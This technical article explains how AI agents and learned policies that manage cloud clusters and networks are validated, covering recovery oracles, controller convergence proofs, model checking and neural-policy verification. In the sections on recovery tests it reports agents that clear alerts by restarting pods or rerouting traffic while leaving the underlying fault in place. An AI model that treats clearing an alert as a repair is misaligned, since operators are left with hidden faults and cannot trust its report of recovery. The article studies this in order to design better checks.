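# Validating AI agents that manage cloud and network infrastructure

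## What these agents do and what counts as recovery

Cloud services and computer networks depend on many settings, such as how many copies of a program are running, which port each copy listens on, and which link a packet leaves by. Engineers have long changed these settings by hand or written programs with fixed rules to change them. Researchers and some companies now give part of this work to *learned agents*, programs that choose actions based on training rather than hand-written rules. One agent adds copies of a program when traffic rises. Another reads the logs during an outage, works out a likely cause and changes a setting. Validating such an agent means finding out whether it returns the system to the configuration its operators intended. Checking that the website loads is not enough, because a system can serve its users well enough for days in a configuration that nobody wanted.

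### Clusters and software-defined networks

A *cloud cluster* is a group of computers that an operator runs as one pool. Its programs run in *containers*, which package a program with the files it needs so that any machine in the pool can run it. Large applications consist of many small programs, or *services*, which call one another over the cluster's internal network. In a social network, for example, one service might compose posts and another look up user accounts. Kubernetes, the dominant open-source system for running clusters, starts containers in units called *pods* and replaces pods that crash. Several identical pods, or *replicas*, usually share the load of one service. Kubernetes gives each service a fixed name and port, so callers don't need to know which pod will answer.

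In a *software-defined network*, a central program decides where traffic goes and the switches simply forward it, as Kreutz, Ramos and colleagues describe in *Software-Defined Networking* (2014). In a conventional network, each router and switch makes its own forwarding decisions, and engineers configure the devices one at a time, often in each vendor's own commands. The central program keeps a view of the whole network and writes rules into tables on the switches, for example through an interface called OpenFlow. Each rule matches some part of the traffic and gives an action, such as forwarding, dropping or altering the packets. Depending on its rules, a switch can act as a router or a firewall. The central program may run on several machines for speed and reliability, but anything that can write to it can redirect traffic across the network.

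### Declared and intended configuration

A *controller* is a program that repeatedly observes a system and changes it. Conventional controllers follow hand-written rules. Those in Kubernetes share one pattern, which the project's documentation page *Controllers* compares to a thermostat. An operator writes the desired state, such as three replicas of a service, into a field named "spec". A controller compares that field with the actual state and acts to remove any difference. If a machine fails and one of the three replicas is lost, the controller requests another. This loop is called *reconciliation*. Kubernetes runs many such loops at once, each responsible for one aspect of the cluster, and its developers accept that a busy cluster may never reach a stable state.

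Reconciliation works towards the *declared configuration*, the desired state that operators have written down in files or a database. The *intended configuration* is the settings they actually want in force, whether or not any file records them correctly. The two usually match. When they differ because of a typing error or an outdated file, reconciliation enforces the error until someone corrects the file. Configuration drift, by contrast, is a difference that has arisen between the declared and the actual configuration, and reconciliation can remove it. More generally, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that what people want from a system "has no authoritative recorded form", and that any written requirement only approximates it. They call the difference the *requirement gap*.

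### A policy that sets the number of replicas

One of the two kinds of learned agent for infrastructure is the *neural policy*, a neural network that maps measurements of a system to a control action. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that lead to higher rewards.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?*, set such policies a small task in a simulated Kubernetes cluster. Every 15 simulated seconds the policy receives six numbers: processor use, memory use, request rate, the response time that 95% of requests stay within, error rate and the current number of replicas. It then picks one of five actions, from removing two replicas to adding two. Before rescaling, the reward at step *t* is

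r_t = −(0.01 × replicas_t + 1.0 × violation_t)

where violation_t is 1 if the service misses its targets for speed or errors and 0 otherwise. One violation thus costs as much as running a hundred replicas for a step. The hand-written competitor is a single line:

new replicas = ⌈current replicas × processor use / 70⌉, kept between 1 and 10.

Four replicas at 90% processor use give 5.14, so the rule asks for six.

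The rule was cheaper on all six traffic patterns than the policies from five of the six learning algorithms. The sixth algorithm's policies settled on a single replica whatever the traffic, which is cheap but left the service failing on every pattern except the flat one. Learning did help on bursty traffic, where a policy from PPO, a widely used algorithm, had 54% fewer violations than the rule at 24% higher cost. The absolute violation counts are hard to interpret because the paper defines a violation as a step and runs 240 steps, yet lists up to 989 violations for one algorithm.

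In this task, the operators want enough replicas for the load and not many more, and the reward is someone's attempt to specify that range. There is no fault to repair and no single right answer that could be stored in a file.

*KIS-S* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system from the same lead author. Its policy queries a monitoring database, picks a replica count and writes it through the Kubernetes interface into the field that a human operator would otherwise edit. Even a bad choice therefore becomes declared configuration, which the conventional controllers work to put into effect through ordinary reconciliation. *Learning to Remember* (2026) describes a more cautious design, in which the policy adjusts the utilisation target (the 70 in the rule above) and a limit on incoming requests, while Kubernetes' own autoscaler, with its fail-safes, still picks the count.

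### An agent that repairs an outage

A *language-model agent* is a language model that reads logs and metrics and issues commands through tools, reading each result before issuing the next command. In a short sample from *AIOpsLab*, Microsoft's framework for testing such agents on live applications, an agent requests the logs of the service that composes posts on a test social network. The logs record refused connections to another service, "user-service", at port 9090, although that service's pod is running. The agent infers a network problem or a wrong setting in how services find each other. The sample ends with this diagnosis. An agent with permission to make changes would then look up the network settings of "user-service", correct them and check that posts go through.

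Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, tested three agents on 90 problems of this kind and counted their commands. The agents issued about 19 to 28 read-only commands before their first change. The most common change was an edit to a setting for Stratus, a research agent built for such work, and a restart for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. This difference matters for validation because a restart alone does not correct a wrong setting.

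Few agents in the literature are allowed to make changes yet. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, audited 22 systems that use language models for operations. Fourteen only give advice, six investigate with read-only access, and two make changes on their own within narrow limits.

### Ending a failure and removing a fault

A *fault* is the underlying defect behind a *failure*, which is the bad behaviour that users see. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the difference with a new release of a payment service that keeps objects in memory without limit. Memory fills, payment calls slow down, the checkout service retries them, and the extra traffic slows everything further until customers abandon their orders. Restarting a pod may bring response times down for a while. Rolling back the release removes the fault, but they count recovery as complete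 only once response times and downstream queues have returned to an acceptable state.

The restart is a *mitigation*, an action that ends or reduces a failure whether or not it removes the fault. *Restoration* removes the fault and returns the system to its intended configuration. An engineer on call at night is often right to mitigate first and look for the fault in the morning, but it is a problem if a test of an agent records the mitigation as a restoration.

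What counts as recovery depends on the *oracle*, the check that decides whether a test run succeeded. Some oracles rely on a *specification*, a set of exactly stated properties that the system must satisfy, such as "every service forwards requests to a port its pods listen on". A specification also helps catch a *regression*, a property that held until the repair broke it.

### Four tests of recovery

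Oracles differ a good deal in what they demand. Four levels are worth keeping apart, each of which includes the ones above it in the list:

1. The alert test: the alert that opened the incident has cleared.
2. The service test: users' requests succeed again, at normal speed.
3. The specification test: every stated property holds, including properties that the failure never touched.
4. The restoration test: the intended configuration is back in force and the fault is gone.

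The levels have to be cumulative because removing a fault does not always end the failure. In a metastable failure, for example, an overload sustains itself after its trigger is gone.

The refused connections to "user-service" resemble a fault that Clark and colleagues inject. In this example, the pods listen on port 9090, but the service's record in Kubernetes forwards requests to port 9999, where nothing listens. Posts fail and an alert fires. The operators keep their declared configuration in a file, and a deployment tool updates the cluster from it. An agent could respond in several ways.

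| What the agent does | Alert clears | Users served | Stated properties hold | Configuration restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts the pods repeatedly | Possibly | No | No | No |
| Sends callers straight to the pods, around the service's record | Yes | Yes | Depends on the properties | No |
| Reapplies a file that itself contains 9999 | No | No | No | No |
| Sets the live port to 9090 but leaves 9999 in the file | Yes | Yes | Depends on the properties | No |
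| Sets 9090 in the file and has the tool apply it | Yes | Yes | Yes, if nothing else changed | Yes |

Restarting pods can satisfy a benchmark's recovery check without fixing the defect. Clark and colleagues report that 8 of 18 mitigation problems in ITBench, an earlier benchmark for such agents, pass if a generic loop keeps restarting pods, because the restarts clear the alert.

Rerouting is the more instructive case. The agent looks up the network addresses of the individual pods and writes them into the settings of every service that calls "user-service". Posts work again, the alert clears, and a customer would notice nothing, but the record still contains the wrong port, 9999. Pods receive new addresses when Kubernetes replaces them, so the next crash or release can bring the outage back. Whoever investigates it then has to sort out both the wrong port and the hard-coded addresses. Any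 new service that calls "user-service" by name fails at once. The specification test misses the rerouting if the specification covers only success rates and response times, but catches it if the specification includes the property about listening ports.

The error could instead be in the file, for example if an engineer typed 9999 there and a colleague later corrected the live setting by hand to get the service running. An agent instructed to remove drift would find that the cluster differs from the file and reapply the file. The live configuration would then match the declared one, but users could no longer post. An oracle that checks only for agreement with the file would record a perfect repair. Correcting only the live port would pass every check of the running service, but the error would return the next time the deployment tool applied the file.

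No program can apply the restoration test in full because, as Krentsel and colleagues point out, nobody has a complete record of what the operators want. Researchers who inject a fault come closest, since they know which setting they changed and what it was before. The oracle in SREGym checks that the injected fault is gone and that the system is healthy, using live measurements such as the share of user requests that succeed. This is much more thorough than the alert test, but it might miss a harmless-looking change that the agent made elsewhere. A service can also work normally for users while a second fault remains. For example, one SREGym problem combines the port error with a scheduling error that keeps a monitoring pod from starting, which users don't notice.

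### Kinds of evidence

Proofs and systematic tests of conventional controllers check whether reconciliation reliably reaches the declared configuration. Agents that act by editing that configuration rely on the controller to do this. Verification of a trained neural policy can establish whether any combination of measurements within a stated range leads to a forbidden action. Checks of a repaired network configuration test whether that one configuration meets its written specification, so they cannot detect violations of properties the specification omits.

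According to Krentsel and colleagues, a sound mathematical proof shows whether an implementation meets its requirements in every situation that a model of the environment allows. It does not close the requirement gap or what they call the *model gap*, the difference between that model and the environment in which the system runs.

Fault-injection trials, in which researchers break a working system on purpose, measure how often an agent succeeds on faults the researchers thought of. More demanding versions add overlapping faults, outdated files or broken tools, and test whether the agent still succeeds. Records from deployed systems include faults nobody planned, but they usually lack a comparison that would separate the agent's contribution from other causes. Zhao and colleagues reserve their highest grade of evidence for controlled comparisons in production that measure both recovery and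 harmful side effects. Their audit includes two systems that can change settings on their own, and neither has evidence of that grade.

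## Proving and testing that conventional controllers converge

Some conventional controllers come with a proof that they return a system to a correct state after a fault. These proofs give the strongest assurance of recovery available for any program that manages infrastructure. They require an exact definition of the correct state and code that a person or another program can follow step by step.

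### Self-stabilisation

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described a very demanding form of recovery in 1974. The designers of a system first define which of its states are *legitimate*, meaning that the system does its job in them. The system is *self-stabilising* if it meets two conditions:

- *Convergence*: from any state at all, the system reaches a legitimate state.
- *Closure*: from a legitimate state, the system only ever moves to other legitimate states.

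"Any state at all" includes states that no ordinary accident would produce, such as a memory full of random values. Designers don't need a list of possible faults, because every fault leaves the system in some state and convergence covers every state, provided that the program itself survives and no new fault interrupts the recovery. Without closure, the system could reach a legitimate state and then move to an illegitimate one.

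### Renaissance, a self-stabilising network

*Renaissance* (Canini, Salem and colleagues, 2017) describes a self-stabilising control system for software-defined networks. Several controllers send instructions to the switches over the same links that carry users' traffic. This saves the cost of a separate management network, but a wrong forwarding rule can cut off the controllers that would correct it.

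Each controller runs a repeating loop. It queries its direct neighbours for the nodes they connect to, then queries those nodes in the same way, and continues until every node it has found to be reachable has replied. It then deletes entries left by controllers it could not reach, installs new rules for its own paths and starts again. The loop must never end, because a fault could make any stopping condition true while another part of the memory was wrong, and nothing would then repair the error.

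In Canini and colleagues' model, packets may often be lost, duplicated or reordered, and up to κ (kappa) links may be down at once, where the designers choose κ. More rarely, a fault may corrupt the memory of any controller or switch in any way, but not the program code. The proof assumes that these rare faults have ended before recovery starts, that at least one controller works, that the network would stay connected after losing any κ links, and that the switches have room for every controller's rules. In a legitimate state, every controller has a correct map of the network, every switch accepts instructions from all the working controllers and no others, and the installed rules connect each controller to every other node even with κ links down.

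From any starting state, the system reaches a legitimate state within

((Δ + 2)D + 1) × ((ΔD + 1)N_S + N_C + 1) frames.

A frame is a stretch of time in which every controller completes at least one pass through its loop and receives the replies. D is the network's diameter, the number of links between the two nodes that are farthest apart. N_S and N_C are upper limits on the numbers of switches and controllers, and Δ is the number of frames that the underlying messaging protocols need to settle.

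The first factor is the time recovery takes without setbacks, as each controller's map and paths grow outwards one link at a time. There are two kinds of setback. A controller whose memory overflows throws away its map, which happens at most once per controller. A controller with an outdated map may also order switches to delete a healthy controller's rules, which happens at most (ΔD + 1)N_S times in all. The second factor is the maximum total number of setbacks plus one, which is the most undisturbed stretches they can leave. Recovery finishes in the first stretch that is long enough.

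With 12 switches, three controllers, a diameter of 5 and Δ set to 4 for illustration, the worst-case bound is 7,936 frames. After a single link fails in a healthy network, recovery takes only a number of frames proportional to D.

Canini and colleagues also ran a prototype on emulated networks of 12 to 208 nodes, repeating each experiment 20 times. They disconnected controllers, switches and links at random, and the recovery times they measured were roughly in line with the analysis. They did not test arbitrary corruption of memory, because that would have meant trying every possible starting state. The prototype also keeps old rules for one round longer than the algorithm in the proof. Only the proof, therefore, supports the claim that the system recovers from any state. That claim covers only control of the network, so a state can count as legitimate even when users' traffic takes a route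 that no operator wanted.

### Eventually stable reconciliation

In Kubernetes, the correct state is not fixed in advance, because operators declare it and keep changing it. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Anvil*, therefore defined a property that applies to whatever configuration they declare. They call it *eventually stable reconciliation* and write it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system changes over time:

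model ⊨ ∀d. □desire(d) ↝ □match(d)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| model | every possible run of the controller in its surroundings, including crashes and delays |
| ⊨ | all of those runs satisfy what follows |
| ∀d | for every configuration d that operators could declare |
| desire(d) | d is the configuration currently declared |
| match(d) | the cluster's current state agrees with d |
| □ | now and at every later moment |
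| ↝ | whenever the left side holds, the right side holds then or at some later moment |

In words, once the operators stop changing the declared configuration, the cluster eventually matches it and stays that way. Self-stabilisation similarly requires a system to reach a correct state and remain correct.

The formula contains no deadline, so a controller that took a year to converge would satisfy it. It also applies only when d stays fixed, so if operators keep changing the declared configuration forever, the formula holds whatever the controller does. Strictly speaking, it guarantees only one success, after the last change. But a controller cannot detect which change is the last, so in practice it has to work for any configuration that stays in force long enough. A learned autoscaler that writes a new replica count into the declared configuration every few seconds may never leave it unchanged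 for that long.

Developers define "match" separately for each controller. For one of the controllers in *Anvil*, it means that certain records exist in Kubernetes' data store and have the declared contents. Other controllers then use those records to start the actual servers. The property therefore guarantees agreement with the declared configuration, even if that configuration contains mistakes.

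### Three controllers with proofs

The controller in that example manages ZooKeeper, a program that distributed applications use to coordinate their work. It has to create a network service, then a configuration record, then a group of servers. Sun and colleagues describe a faulty version that skips the first two steps if the service already exists. This works until the controller crashes just after creating the service. When Kubernetes restarts it, the controller finds the service, moves on to the servers and never creates the configuration record, however often the loop runs.

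Anvil is a framework for writing a controller in Rust along with a proof, which the tool Verus checks. The developer writes the controller as a series of small steps, each with at most one request to the cluster, and proves that every step corresponds to a step in an abstract description of the controller. A second proof combines this description with a model of the controller's environment, which includes the network, the data store and several built-in controllers. In this model, the controller can crash and its requests can fail any number of times, because a proof that allowed for only one crash would be of little use. The model also assumes that the faults eventually stop, since a controller that crashed at every step could never finish its work.

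The second proof has two halves. The first shows that the controller's surroundings settle down: faults end, outdated requests leave the network and the built-in controllers stop interfering. The second shows that, whatever state the cluster is in by then, the controller finishes its current pass and starts a new one, which creates or corrects every record. After that, no possible next action stops the cluster from matching its desired state.

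Sun and colleagues proved the property for controllers that manage ZooKeeper, the message broker RabbitMQ and the logging service FluentBit. Each controller has 1,134 to 1,598 lines of code and 7,228 to 8,395 lines of proof, and took about two and a half person-months to write and verify. For RabbitMQ, they also proved that the controller never reduces the number of replicas, since a reduction could lose data. The proofs exposed four bugs in early versions of their controllers, and some of these bugs were also in the widely used controllers they took as references.

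Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUBEDIRECT*, studied a faster variant of Kubernetes in which some controllers message each other directly instead of going through the central data store. Those controllers no longer share a single record of the cluster's state, so convergence had to be established again. They used TLA+, a language for describing and checking system designs, to check that the cluster still converges to the desired state. They checked a description of the design, whereas Anvil connects the proof to the code that runs.

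### Safe steps that never settle

Much verification work concerns *safety* properties, which hold when something bad never happens. Convergence is a *liveness* property, which holds when something good eventually happens. Proving that each step is safe does not prove that a controller converges.

Suppose that two controllers can set the number of copies of a service. One has a desired count of five and the other a desired count of three. The first raises the count to five, the second finds two copies too many and removes them, the first adds them again, and this continues for ever. If the safety rule is to keep between one and ten copies, every step obeys it. In temporal logic, with ◇ for "now or at some later moment", three statements about this cluster come apart:

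- □(1 ≤ copies ≤ 10) is true, because the count never leaves the safe range.
- □◇(copies = 5) is true, because the count keeps returning to five.
- ◇□(copies = 5) is false, because the count never stays at five.

Only the third statement expresses convergence to five. A test that stops as soon as the count reaches five would pass, so a test of recovery has to keep checking the count after the first match. A filter that approves an agent's commands one at a time would also miss the problem, since each command is acceptable on its own.

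While verifying their RabbitMQ controller, Sun and colleagues found that a naming rule copied from the official controller could give the network services of two different RabbitMQ clusters the same name. When this happened, the controller kept switching the shared record between the two clusters' declared configurations, so neither cluster stayed in its desired state. They discovered the problem because they could not complete the proof, and they changed the naming rule.

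The proof covers conflicts only with controllers in the model. Operators can install others, and a learned agent that edits the cluster also writes to the same records. If the agent corrects only the live copy of a setting, it and the deployment tool could keep undoing each other's changes, as the two controllers in the example do.

### Searching the interleavings with Kivi

*Kivi* (Liu, Lim et al., 2023) checks for such conflicts with a *model checker*, a program that explores every state a model can reach. Users give Kivi their cluster's settings, the events to consider, such as a machine failure, and the property that should hold. Kivi contains models of six common Kubernetes controllers, with logic taken from the Kubernetes source code, and tries the possible orders of controller actions and events. If an order violates the property, Kivi returns that order as a counterexample.

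The number of possible orders grows very quickly with the number of controllers. Two controllers that take three steps each can interleave in 20 ways, and four such controllers in 369,600. Kivi therefore starts with the smallest cluster that makes sense and enlarges it until it finds a violation or reaches a size limit. Liu and colleagues expect any violation to show up in a small cluster. Their experiments support this but do not prove it, so a run that finds no violation is weaker evidence than one of Anvil's theorems.

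In eight test cases based on failures that Kubernetes users had reported, Kivi found the violation in every faulty configuration and raised no false alarms. Three machines and six pods were enough to show the problem in every case. When Kivi started with small clusters, most searches took less than 100 seconds and all finished within 25 minutes. Searches that did not start this way ran past 10,000 seconds on clusters of 50 machines or fewer. Kivi also found two previously unknown issues in a Kubernetes controller.

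One of the eight cases is an endless loop among three controllers. A user had configured the scheduler, which assigns pods to machines, to spread ten pods evenly over five machines if possible, but also to prefer certain machines. The scheduler placed the pods unevenly, as these settings allowed. The descheduler, which removes badly placed pods, was configured to require an even spread. It evicted pods, a third controller created replacements to keep the total at ten, and the scheduler placed them unevenly again. Kivi reproduced the loop with three machines and six pods.

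In another case, the declared configuration was impossible to satisfy. A cluster had two machines in one zone and one machine in another. The user wanted six pods and set two reasonable rules. The number of pods on any two machines could differ by at most one, and so could the number in the two zones. Five pods fit, with two and one on the machines in the first zone and two on the machine in the second. If the sixth goes on the machine with one pod, the zones hold four and two. If it goes in the second zone, one machine has three pods and another has one. The sixth pod therefore never starts, and an agent could retry for ever, because the only remedy is to change the configuration.

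A third case resembles an incomplete repair. Maintenance takes one machine out of service, and Kubernetes moves its pods elsewhere. When the machine comes back, the pods stay where they are, because the scheduler does not move pods that it has already placed. Users notice nothing, and a check of the pod count would record a full recovery, but the pods now share fewer machines, so the next machine failure can take down too many at once.

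### Tests of real code

Tests run the actual program instead of a model, but they cover only the runs that someone tries. *Sieve*, the tool described in *Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers* (2022), chooses those runs systematically. It disturbs a controller's view of the cluster in ways the controller should tolerate. For example, the controller may receive an outdated state, miss a brief one, or restart with a job half done. Sieve then compares how the cluster changes with and without the disturbance. If the disturbed run ends in a different state, the controller probably has a bug.

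By the time of publication, Sieve had found 46 serious bugs in ten popular controllers. Developers had confirmed 35 of them and fixed 22. Sieve's false alarm rate was 3.5%.

The comparison needs no written specification because the undisturbed run supplies the expected result. It therefore cannot reveal an error that occurs in both runs, such as a controller always setting the wrong port.

Acto, a tool that Gu, Sun and colleagues presented in 2023, varies the task instead of the controller's view. It generates a sequence of desired states, for example more replicas, then a new version, then a different storage setting, and checks after each change that the controller has reached the new state. Some sequences first put the system into an error state and then declare a valid configuration, to check whether the controller can recover, as it must when a human operator corrects a bad setting.

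Sun and colleagues report that, in 16 popular controllers, the two tools together found 70 bugs that kept a controller from ever reaching the desired state, 69% of all the bugs detected. That implies about 101 bugs in total, of which Acto would have found roughly 55 if the tools' findings do not overlap. A proof of eventually stable reconciliation rules out all 70, but the other 31% or so were bugs of other kinds.

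Convergence is hard to test. A shorter article by Sun, Gu and colleagues (2024), also titled *Anvil*, points out that an outside observer cannot tell whether a controller is stuck or merely slow. A tester has to choose a time limit, and any limit will sometimes be wrong. Tests can also miss bugs that depend on rare timings. The widely used ZooKeeper controller had a bug similar to one found during the ZooKeeper proof. Earlier fault-injection testing of that controller had missed it because it appears only if a crash occurs at a particular moment under a particular workload.

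Testing is useful even after a proof. After verifying their three controllers, Sun and colleagues ran 993 functional tests generated by Acto and 854 crash tests using a version of Sieve. The crash tests found no bugs. The functional tests found one, which the proof had missed because it relied on an assumed description of ZooKeeper's interface that was incomplete.

Most controllers in use have no such proof. *Garen* (2026) analyzes 51 bugs in Kubernetes controllers that lead to inconsistent states. Many remain unresolved, and maintainers often reject proposed fixes because they would slow the system down or break compatibility. A repair can therefore fail because of a controller bug even when the agent has declared the right configuration. A trial that checks only the final state would count this failure against the agent.

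### What carries over to learned agents

Eventually stable reconciliation depends only on the sequence of states that the cluster passes through, not on how a controller reaches its decisions. Sun (2025) uses this sequence as a common description of controllers for both proofs and tests. It also makes sense to ask whether a cluster managed by a neural policy or a language-model agent reaches the right configuration after a fault and stays there.

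Testers can also adapt the comparison of end states to agents. A language-model agent may act differently each time it faces the same fault, so the trial needs several runs, and a single undisturbed run is a poor reference. The configuration recorded before the fault is a better reference, provided it was the intended one. Testers can also stop an agent halfway through a repair and restart it without its notes. The faulty ZooKeeper controller failed in this situation, and an agent that keeps its plan only in the text of its current session could fail the same way.

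These proofs do not carry over to AI agents. Anvil's method matches each step of the code to a step in an abstract description, and the developer reasons about what each step does. A neural policy computes its action from a large set of learned numbers that do not divide into such steps. Nobody can write down in advance which command a language-model agent will issue in response to a given log entry.

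Operators can still get part of the guarantee by having the agent propose a declared configuration and a verified controller carry it out. The controller's proof then covers crashes, delays and half-finished changes on the way to that configuration, as long as the agent leaves its proposal unchanged for long enough and nothing outside the proof's model interferes. Any loss of speed appears modest. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the verified RabbitMQ and FluentBit controllers were faster on average than the ones in common use, while the verified ZooKeeper controller took about twice as long, 439 milliseconds against 212.

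A verified controller can also enforce a few fixed rules against the agent. The RabbitMQ controller would not reduce the number of replicas even if an agent asked for fewer. But if the agent asked for the wrong version of RabbitMQ, the controller would reliably install that version.

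## Verifying trained neural policies

Proofs for conventional controllers don't apply to neural policies, but a trained policy's network is a fixed formula, and often a fairly small one. A program can therefore work out what the formula does for every input in a range, including untested ones.

A trained neural policy is a formula that alternates weighted sums with a simple non-linear function, usually ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) describes a check as a query with three parts: a network N, a condition P on its input and a condition Q on its output. Q describes the behaviour that the operators want to rule out. The verifier searches for an input x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold. Any such input is a counterexample, a situation in which the policy misbehaves.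 If the verifier proves that none exists, the policy avoids that behaviour for every input that satisfies P. In practice, many searches run out of time without an answer.

### Bounds, cuts and cases

Suppose that a policy changes the number of copies of a service by

a = 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.45),

where x is the load as a fraction of capacity. The operators want it never to remove copies while the load is between 0.6 and 0.8. P is therefore 0.6 ≤ x ≤ 0.8, and Q is a < 0.

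*Bound propagation* computes bounds on the output of each layer in turn, for the whole range of loads. Here x − 0.5 lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so the first term of the formula lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The term that the policy subtracts lies between 0.15 and 0.35. The result therefore lies between 0.2 − 0.35 = −0.15 and 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45. These bounds do not rule out a negative result.

The true range is much narrower. Both ReLUs are positive at these loads, so the formula simplifies to a = x − 0.55, which runs from 0.05 to 0.25. The interval is too wide because its lower end combines one term at a load of 0.6 with the other at a load of 0.8, and the load cannot have both values at once. Cutting the range into smaller pieces reduces this error:

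| Load | First term | Subtracted term | Bounds on a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.20 | 0.00 to 0.15 |
| 0.65 to 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.20 |
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.25 |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.30 |

No lower bound is negative, so the property holds over the whole range. *Branch and bound* cuts the range only where needed. Here it would first cut the range in half, prove the property for the upper half, and cut only the lower half again, which makes three pieces instead of four. The saving matters because real policies have more inputs, and cutting each of 25 inputs into four would produce about 10¹⁵ pieces.

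*Constraint solving* instead splits the network's behavior into cases. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and in each combination of these cases the network is a linear formula that a solver can handle exactly. Some solvers search through the combinations directly, while others represent each ReLU's case by a variable that must be 0 or 1. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations, but bounds can eliminate many of them. In the example, the bounds show that both ReLUs pass their inputs on, leaving one of the four combinations.

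All these results depend on the range. If the operators extend it down to a load of 0.4, the solver finds a counterexample at x = 0.5, where a = −0.05. The policy reduces the number of copies at any load between 0.45 and 0.55.

### Several decisions in a row

A policy acts repeatedly, and each action can change what it measures next. Eliyahu and colleagues' tool, whiRL, therefore models the policy together with its environment. A relation T(x, x′) defines which states x′ can follow a state x. To look t steps ahead, whiRL links t copies of the network through T in one query, which raises the worst case from 2ⁿ to 2^(t·n) combinations. This was feasible in 2021 because policies for computer systems tend to be small, since they receive a few measurements chosen by experts, whereas image networks have to extract features from raw pixels.

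Eliyahu and colleagues applied whiRL to three published policies. Aurora sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the Internet, Pensieve chooses the quality of the next piece of a video, and DeepRM assigns jobs to a cluster's processors and memory. whiRL checks only a fixed number of steps ahead, so it is good at finding violations but can rarely prove there are none. It found, for example, that Aurora can lower its rate when all recent measurements are excellent.

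Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the tool to runs of any length with a method called *k-induction*. It searches for k consecutive states, starting anywhere, none of which is good:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ: T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬good(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬good(xₖ)

If no such sequence exists, the system can never go k steps without a good state, however long it runs. For Aurora, they proved in seconds, with k = 2, that the policy keeps returning to rate increases as long as conditions stay excellent. Proving that it lowers the rate while heavy losses persist required k = 5 and took about four and a half hours. Aurora's network has a single hidden layer of 48 neurons.

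These proofs also include a deadline, which eventually stable reconciliation lacks. Under persistent heavy losses, at least one of any five consecutive decisions lowers the rate. But the proofs have the form □◇good, not ◇□good. Aurora could repeatedly lower the rate once and then raise it four times without violating the property, so it may never settle, like the two conflicting controllers in the previous section. "Good" also describes the policy's action here, so the proofs don't show that the losses ever stop.

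DeepRM is the case closest to cloud operations. Eliyahu and colleagues showed that it never prefers to wait when the whole cluster is free and its queue is full of small jobs, which is what an operator would want. They also found cases in which the cluster was full and DeepRM still did not prefer to wait. Amir and colleagues then proved that, whenever all the jobs in the queue are identical, DeepRM prefers starting job 2 to waiting, whatever the state of the cluster. DeepRM therefore has the desirable property for a bad reason, and an operator who had proved only that property might have wrongly concluded that the policy takes free capacity into account.

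### Properties over ranges

Many earlier checks started from one concrete input and tested whether small changes around it altered the decision. An engineer had to choose each input, and the result covered only its immediate surroundings. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, let the starting input vary as well. Their properties have the form

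∀x ∈ X, ∀s with lᵢ ≤ sᵢ ≤ uᵢ: f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d

where π is the policy, X the range of inputs, s a small change to the measurements, f a comparison of the two resulting actions and d a tolerance. They study two kinds of property:

- *Robustness*: every measurement may move by up to ε in either direction, and f(y, z) = |y − z|. Small measurement errors must not cause large changes in the action.
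- *Monotonicity*: only chosen measurements move, in one direction, and f measures how far the action moves the wrong way. If the action should rise with the measurement, f(y, z) = y − z. (The paper prints z − y for this case, which would limit increases instead.)

Their tool, diffRL, joins two copies of the network, one with input x and the other with x + s. It generates one query for each pair of actions that would break the property. For example, the simulated autoscaler from the first section has five actions. Suppose its operators require that higher processor use alone never leads to a lower action. Ten pairs break this rule, such as adding one replica before the rise and removing one after it. If a verifier rules out all ten, it has proved the property, because the split into queries involves no approximation.

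Zangooei and colleagues tested three policies with ε = 0.01 and a limit of ten minutes per query.

| Policy | Decision | Inputs | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | One of six video qualities | 25 | 27,142 or 103,174 parameters |
| CMARS | Units of radio capacity for one group of users, at 15 or 30 levels | 19 | Two or three hidden layers of 32 neurons |
| Aurora | Change in sending rate, on a continuous scale | 9 | Hidden layers of 128 neurons |

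In the most striking counterexample, which concerns CMARS, the policy with 30 levels allocates 3 units in a lightly loaded radio cell, but 29 if its measurements shift by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a busier cell, a small shift makes a policy with 15 levels drop from 9 units to 1. Replaying ordinary traffic would probably miss such cases because they occupy small parts of the input range.

The tolerances were generous, since the queries checked only for jumps of at least three of Pensieve's six quality levels and at least 8 or 16 units for CMARS. A CMARS policy with 30 levels could pass the robustness check and still change its allocation by 15 units because of measurement noise.

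Smaller networks were easier to verify. The smaller version of Pensieve left about 45% fewer queries unresolved than the larger one, although the two earned nearly the same reward throughout training. With 15 levels, CMARS had many more violations with three hidden layers than with two. Some of the dangerous pairs that a verifier had ruled out for an earlier version of Pensieve became possible after further training, so a policy that continues to learn in operation needs a new proof after each update.

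No single solver was enough to verify all the networks. For the larger Pensieve network, about 60% of the resolved queries were settled by only one of the two applicable solvers, while the other ran out of time. Only the solver that uses 0-or-1 variables settled every query for the two-layer CMARS networks, but on one of the three-layer networks, Marabou, which searches through the cases, found up to 30% more violations.

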